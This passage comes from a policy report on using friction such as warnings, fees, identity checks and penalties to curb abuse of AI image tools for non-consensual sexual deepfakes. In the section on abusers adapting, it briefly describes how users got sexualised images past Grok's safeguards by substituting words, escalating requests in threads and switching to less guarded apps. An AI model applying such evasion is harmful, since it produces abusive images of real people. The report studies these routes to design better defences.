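The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security, where people see many warnings, most of which turn out not to matter. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people responded less to a warning the second time they saw it. Their response kept falling with each repetition, and did so faster for security warnings than for ordinary software messages. Attention recovered after a period without warnings.

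In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that behaviour changes too. Over three weeks, participants became much less likely to heed warnings about app permissions. The decline was considerably smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, which supports the advice from the Twitter trial to vary a prompt's design.

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people who had got used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance between the two messages, not to tiredness. A later paper with the same main title, based on two field experiments and another brain-imaging study, found that the problem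 shrinks if the warning looks different from the notification or requires a different kind of response.

If a platform uses the same grey box for its consent prompt and for requests to rate the app, people could get used to dismissing the box before they ever see the consent prompt. Showing the consent prompt to everyone on every edit makes this worse. Someone who edits 20 harmless pictures a day would see it 600 times a month, and would probably click without reading by the time an edit raised a real question of consent. The same habit could make them click past a scam warning, so the platform's caution could leave them less safe.

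These studies are an imperfect match because people may have less reason to read a prompt about abuse, which protects someone else, than a security warning, which protects the reader.

Elangovan and colleagues, whose browser extension warned people about problems in chatbot answers, recommend focusing warnings on serious concerns, cutting redundant ones and letting users control how often they appear. User control makes sense when warnings protect the user, but when they are meant to deter abuse, the people who most need them would be the first to turn them off.

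### Exclusion by price and identity

A charge excludes people who can't afford it or don't have a bank card, whatever they want to use the tool for. X charges $8 a month, or $96 a year.

If 30 requests in 1,000 are abusive and a charge deters legitimate and abusive users at the same rate, it stops about 32 legitimate requests for each abusive one. During a craze in which half of all requests are abusive, the ratio falls to one to one. A charge is therefore easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent one, unless abusers are much less willing to pay than other users.

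Age checks provide the best evidence on how many lawful users an identity check might deter. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks* reports a poll of 2,196 people in Great Britain in August 2025. Although 69% supported age checks on platforms that may host harmful content, only 48% said they would be likely to submit proof of age to access a website. The figure was 37% for social media and 14% for pornography sites. Payment details were especially unpopular, with 68% saying they would be unlikely to use a credit card to prove their age.

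People seem more willing to complete age checks than they say they are. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third after the rules took effect, much less than the Ipsos poll might suggest.

That third doesn't measure how many lawful adults gave up, because it includes children, whom the checks are supposed to keep out, and some people who disappeared from the British figures because a virtual private network (VPN) made them seem to be in another country. It also covers many sites that never added checks. But some adults did stay away. Among former users of pornography sites who told Ofcom that they wouldn't return because of concerns about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share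 personal information and 71% didn't trust the companies doing the checks.

Long checks can also lead users to give up. One pornography provider dropped digital identity services after a week because the process was "long" and people were abandoning it. On the pornography services that Ofcom analysed, digital identity services accounted for 2% of completed checks, compared with 68% for facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from their face.

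Many people who avoid a check still get what they want, but with more trouble or risk. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied US states where age-verification laws led prominent adult sites to block all local users. The restrictions affected about half of the time people had spent on top adult sites. Of that affected time, 60% continued through VPNs, 20% moved to sites that ignored the law, and only 20% ended. These figures measure the effect of a block. A check that adults could pass might have led fewer of them to use VPNs or other sites.

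*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) found that three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for one that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%.

The sites people move to can be worse. The Independent reported a poll for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which nearly 45% of UK pornography users said they had visited sites without age checks since the rules began. Of those, 39% had watched something there that made them uncomfortable. Some had presumably used these sites before then, so the checks didn't cause all of these experiences.

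These figures may not apply directly to image tools. People are more embarrassed to link their name to pornography than to a photo editor, so fewer might refuse an identity check for the editor. But many would also want the editor less, and someone who only wanted to decorate a photo of their dog probably wouldn't look for their passport.

### Loss of anonymity

An age check doesn't have to reveal who someone is. Several pornography services told Ofcom that the companies checking ages send them only a pass or a fail. Two social media services said the personal data never leaves the user's device.

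An identity check meant to deter abuse takes away more privacy than a well-designed age check, because it works only if someone can later connect the account with a person. Those with the most to lose include people hiding from a violent former partner, gay people who haven't told their families, and satirists living under a hostile government.

Stored documents can also leak. In 2025, a breach at a Discord contractor may have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review age appeals, so some of those users may have handed over their documents only because a system had misjudged their age.

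In the United States, *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active age-verification laws, 16 of which explicitly require government-issued identification. It warns that this increases the risk of surveillance and data breaches and may discourage adults from lawful expression.

Friction can also harm people who never use the restricted service. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that when people use VPNs or Tor to avoid an age check, governments may be tempted to ban or block those tools. Companies use VPNs to give employees access to their systems, and many people use Tor for reasons unrelated to age limits. An identity check on image tools would probably create less of this pressure than a national age limit, but a platform might still start blocking VPN users to enforce the check.

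### What friction costs the platform

The checks themselves are cheap. The services Ofcom analysed paid a median of about £0.06 per check, so checking a million users once would cost around £60,000. Losing users can cost much more, especially for a site that earns money by showing adverts to many people. Ofcom thinks this lost revenue may discourage some services from introducing checks.

Friction can drive away legitimate users without reducing a platform's revenue. One service told Ofcom that its revenue had stayed stable although its traffic fell, because the remaining users were more engaged. A company may lose little revenue by excluding thousands of teenagers who spend nothing, but it would lose money by removing an abuser who pays for a subscription. This gives platforms a reason to prefer a charge to a consent step, since a charge brings in revenue and a consent step only reduces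 use.

Companies also tend to choose friction that few people notice. Four of the social media services that Ofcom analysed rely first on age inference, which guesses a user's age from their behaviour and requires no action from most people. Most of these services said they had compared methods on friction, privacy intrusion and protection. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about how well some of these systems work, and says they may have missed large numbers of children.

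Limiting when checks appear can serve both the platform and its users. Five other social media services asked for an age check only when someone tried to reach particular content or features, and 2% to 5% of their active UK users completed one each month. An image tool could similarly check only realistic edits of other people, leaving users free to edit landscapes and their own drawings. That would spare most legitimate users the friction without giving up much protection.

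Twitter abandoned the comment box, which worked against the company's interests. The box had cut sharing by about a fifth, which was arguably its purpose. A business can much more easily accept a prompt that the average user sees twice in six weeks.

Competition makes companies even more reluctant to add friction. Ofcom examined traffic to 17 pornography sites without age checks and found that ten gained visitors after other sites introduced checks. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Ofcom has fined seven providers so far, with the largest fine at £1.35 million, and it considers how much a company gained by not complying when it sets a fine. Fines like these don't protect a platform that adds friction voluntarily from losing users to rivals that don't.

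## How determined abusers adapt

Determined abusers can reword the request, switch accounts or use another tool. Researchers have seen people do all three, but nobody has measured how often friction causes them to. The best study of displacement found that fake sexual images became more common on other websites after a large site closed, but it couldn't establish whether the same people had moved.

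### Getting round the obstacle

The simplest way to adapt is to disguise the request. On Twitter, 18% of the revisions that Katsaros and colleagues labelled by hand merely disguised a swear word. That is about 4% of all prompted replies, roughly half the share that became milder.

These users weren't necessarily evading anything, because Twitter's prompt let them send the original reply. Some may have thought asterisks made it more polite. A user whose request is blocked has a much stronger reason to disguise it, so the 18% may well understate how often this happens when a tool refuses. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents on X, in which Lefkowitz found substitute words that people used to get sexualised images past Grok's safeguards.

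Other people divide a request into milder ones. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harms, describes how requests to Grok under women's photos often formed threads that grew more and more vulgar. ISD doesn't say how many threads did this, and strangers may have been egging each other on rather than splitting up a request. A trigger that checks only the latest step will detect a small change each time. Comparing each new image with the original photo would solve much of this problem.

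Some people don't have to change their requests. After X restricted Grok's public replies, they could use the less guarded app or website, or pay to carry on as before. A flat fee costs the heaviest abusers the least per image. The nine most active users in Fontana and colleagues' sample each made roughly one abusive image a day, so an $8 monthly subscription would have cost them less than 30 cents an image.

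There is little direct evidence on how often abusers open new accounts, but accounts are clearly easy to obtain. ISD cites an investigation by Graphika, a social network analysis company, into about 45,000 X accounts that advertised a single nudification service and were very probably automated or fake. Fontana and colleagues spread their data collection over ten accounts because X was more likely to limit or block one busy account. An abuser could get round a rate limit in the same way.

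### The tools outside

A user who gives up on a platform's own image tool can go to a website made for turning photos of people into fake nudes. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 of these sites as of August 2024. None checked whether the person in the photo had agreed. Half let visitors browse without an account, and four never required one, even from paying users.

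An image on these sites cost $0.64 on average. Gibson and colleagues contrast this with the $87.50 that people charged for a custom video on MrDeepFakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes that has since closed. The comparison exaggerates the fall in price, since a video takes more work than an image. But they are probably right that the sites have "erased the friction" that once put off people who were only curious.

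The market has grown since then. In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that turn photos of real people into sexual images. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month, although that total presumably counts people who used several sites more than once. Most give new users a few free images and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 per image. Of the 163 sites accessible from the UK, two checked visitors' ages, 61 asked them to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did neither.

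A social platform that adds a fee or an identity check therefore competes with sites that usually require neither for the first picture, and it may also be advertising those sites. Social media sent about 5.8 million visits to the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026, including 1.3 million from X. That was under 4% of their traffic, but it probably included many newcomers, since regular users can go straight to a site they know. In Thorn's small sample of young people who had made deepfake nudes, 71% had learned about the tools through social media.

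On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times in about five months. Facebook and Instagram ran more than 600 copies of one advert for another tool. Removing these adverts and links would make it harder for abusers to switch to a worse tool, without affecting people who edit their own holiday photos.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works, at least for a while. When ISD searched Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, it easily found apps that advertised undressing. The same searches in June found none. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often people on six Reddit communities mentioned nudification apps. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply in October 2025, when its owner changed the terms to allow it to cancel the credits people earned by recruiting others. Many of the remaining mentions were complaints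 about lost credits, and some users had switched to other apps.

### What is known about displacement

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed about a week later, saying a service provider had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on the anonymous message board 4chan and on two pornography sites they call A and B.

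They used a synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences in which researchers build the comparison group. For each site, they weighted sections devoted to other kinds of pornography so that, before the vote, their combined trend matched that of the section for fakes. They then used this combination to predict what would have happened to the fakes without the law and the closure.

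| Section | Posts per week, compared with the prediction | Newly active contributors per week, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes and other fakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

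The 4chan section matters most for ordinary victims. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 of its opening posts from the text alone and found that 86% asked for a fake sexual image. Most of the people in the pictures seemed to be private individuals, such as colleagues, classmates and girlfriends. The increase there is less certain than its size suggests, because the researchers had so few sections to compare it with that even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

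Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity elsewhere. Their results make a large fall on these sites unlikely, but the increases have other possible explanations. AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have produced more fakes without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison. On site A, the increase began around mid-March, six weeks before the vote. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April.

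The size of the increase on site A also suggests that migration was not the only cause. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, but an earlier study had counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. The researchers may have counted some people twice, because they treated anyone returning after two months as newly active, and others may have been MrDeepFakes visitors who had never posted before. Even so, former MrDeepFakes contributors probably do not account for the whole increase.

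Closing a website is also a poor model for friction, because the site's regular users have to stop or move, whereas someone who sees a prompt can click through it. People who had joined a forum for sexual deepfakes were presumably more committed than someone playing with an image button on Instagram, so the study is better evidence about determined abusers than about casual ones.

Other signs suggest that abusers move to new sites after a ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members of Reddit's deepfakes community went to MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned the community. When Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned models of real people in 2025, about 5,000 of the banned models reportedly reappeared on another site, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). However, a handful of people could have copied all of those files,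 so the figure doesn't show how many users moved.

Medeiros and colleagues noticed more talk of image-making tools on another part of 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have sent people there. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare this with the amount of talk before it.

People who move elsewhere don't always get what they want. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 posts on 4chan that asked someone else to make an image, and found replies offering a picture or a tool for only 62 (0.4%). The real share is probably higher, because their software often failed to recognise what a post was doing. Still, a casual abuser who has to ask strangers for a picture may get nothing and give up.

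More persistent users can learn to make the images themselves. Of 172 named users who posted fakes, 71 had first appeared on the board in some other role, usually chatting. Of those 71, 40 had been in contact with people who gave instructions. Medeiros and colleagues don't report how many users had such contact but never made anything, so it isn't clear how much the instructions mattered.

### Why many abusers may not move

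Casual abusers may lose interest. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change how a woman looked between November 2025 and the end of March 2026. Most date from the end of December to 11 January, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. ISD thinks Grok had stopped complying by then, but Fontana and colleagues found that it still complied with some such requests.

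The people who stopped asking Grok may have gone to nudification sites instead. If many had, traffic to those sites should have jumped in January. ISD published only totals and averages covering several months, so its figures can't show whether it did. ISD could presumably get monthly figures from the same traffic data, which would be an easy first test of whether people switched.

An outside tool also lacks the audience that many abusers want. Grok posted its pictures directly under the woman's own photo, where she and her followers would see them. ISD concluded from the requests it read that many people wanted the woman to know about the abuse and wanted others to watch. Someone who makes the same picture on a nudification site still has to find an audience for it.

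Abusers who make images with outside tools can sometimes find a very large audience on a platform. In January 2024, one post on X with AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift got more than 45 million views within 17 hours, Gibson and colleagues report. Few people's pictures would spread like that, but an abuser who wants to humiliate a classmate only has to reach her school. A platform that adds friction to its own image tool therefore also needs to check the pictures people upload. Friction inside the platform does even less to stop people who want a picture only for themselves, since an outside tool suits them just as well.

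### Fewer abusers or fewer images

Suppose 100 people would misuse an image tool and make 200 abusive images in total. Eighty are casual abusers who would make one image each, and the other 20 are determined abusers who would make six each. Friction that stops half of the casual abusers and none of the determined ones cuts the number of abusers by 40% but the number of images by only 20%.

The proportions are roughly realistic. In the Grok sample, 80% of the abusive users appeared only once and accounted for 44% of the images. In the Twitter trial, 63% of users wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt, and those replies made up about 31% of all qualifying replies.

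The table adds displacement to the example. In the second row, ten of the 40 casual abusers who stop using the platform's tool make their image elsewhere. In the third row, no casual abusers move, but five determined abusers move to a site without limits and make twice as many images there.

| What happens | Abusers on the platform | Images on the platform | Images everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the casual abusers stop | −40% | −20% | −20% |
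| Ten of them move to an outside tool | −40% | −20% | −15% |
| Five determined abusers leave and double their output | −45% | −35% | −5% |

The third result prevents the fewest images, but it would look best to a company that looked only at its own platform. Those five abusers might reach fewer people from outside the platform, so the harm could still fall by more than 5%. The company would need to count views as well as images to know.

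To replace these invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to measure how many abusive images each person makes across all their accounts, what share of each group stops, how many people move, and how many images they make afterwards. They should also count the people in the images. If each casual abuser in the example targets one person and each determined abuser targets two, with no overlap, the friction in the first row spares a third of the victims.

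Researchers would also have to decide, before the friction begins, who counts as casual, for instance from how often people had tried before. If they call everyone who gives up "casual", friction will seem to work on casual abusers whatever its real effect. Determined abusers may also be easier to deter than they are in the example. On Twitter, the most frequent offenders cancelled their first prompted reply as often as everyone else. If friction stopped 40% of both groups, the number of images would also fall by 40%.

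### Using friction with penalties

Friction can help a platform deal with the people it doesn't stop, most obviously by providing evidence of intent. In England and Wales, a user who creates or requests a fake intimate image of an adult commits no offence if he reasonably believes that the person shown has agreed. A user who has read a warning about consent and gone ahead will find it harder to claim that he never thought about whether the person had agreed.

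A badly designed prompt could help an abuser. If it only asks the user to tick a box saying that the person depicted agreed, an abuser can later point to the tick as a sign of good faith. Asking for that person's account name would be more useful, because the platform could then check with them.

The platform can also increase the penalty with each attempt. It might warn a user after a first doubtful request, suspend their access to the image tool for a week after a confirmed abusive one, and close their account after another. In the Grok sample, X could have prevented 45% of cases by cutting people off after their first abusive image, but only between 23% and 33% by waiting until their third, by calculation from the same totals.

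These penalties should depend on abuse that a person has confirmed, since triggers are wrong too often. Otherwise, a writer or artist whose work repeatedly sets off the trigger could lose an account without having abused anyone.

Losing an account is a weak punishment if a new one takes two minutes to open. An access condition makes it harder to return, because the person has to pay again or prove who they are. The penalty also makes the identity check more useful by giving the user something to lose.

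Companies can also sue users, as xAI did in July, but a single lawsuit probably won't deter many people. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A small penalty that nearly always follows misuse may therefore deter more people than a rare lawsuit.

A delay can give reviewers time to check a doubtful image before it goes public, and the work would be manageable. Fontana and colleagues' model flagged about 5% of the conversations with images. At that rate, if Grok posted 50,000 images a day and each flagged one took a minute to review, X would need about six people on eight-hour shifts. For 500,000 images a day, it would need about 55. Reviewers would still disagree about some images, as the researchers did when they couldn't tell whether an image showed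 a real person or whether a change made it more intimate.

The delay achieves nothing if nobody acts during it. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported test images on X as non-consensual nudity. X had removed none of them after three weeks, but it promptly removed images reported for breach of copyright.

There seems to be no published trial of friction combined with growing penalties on a generative feature. A platform could run one by randomly assigning users to two groups at their first confirmed abusive request, which it would refuse in both. One group would see only the ordinary refusal. The other would also see a warning that they will lose the image tool if they try again, and the platform would have to enforce it.

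The researchers would then count further abusive attempts for several months, since a drop within one session can't show whether people come back. They should link accounts that share a payment card or a device, and record how many penalties the platform reverses on appeal. If the threat works, people in the second group will make fewer attempts across all their accounts and won't upload more fakes made with other tools.

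The count would still miss images that people make elsewhere and never upload. To look for these, the platform could introduce the penalties in some countries before others and compare visits to nudification sites from each group of countries. This comparison could detect only a large shift, because a few thousand people leaving one platform would hardly be noticeable among 40 million monthly visits.
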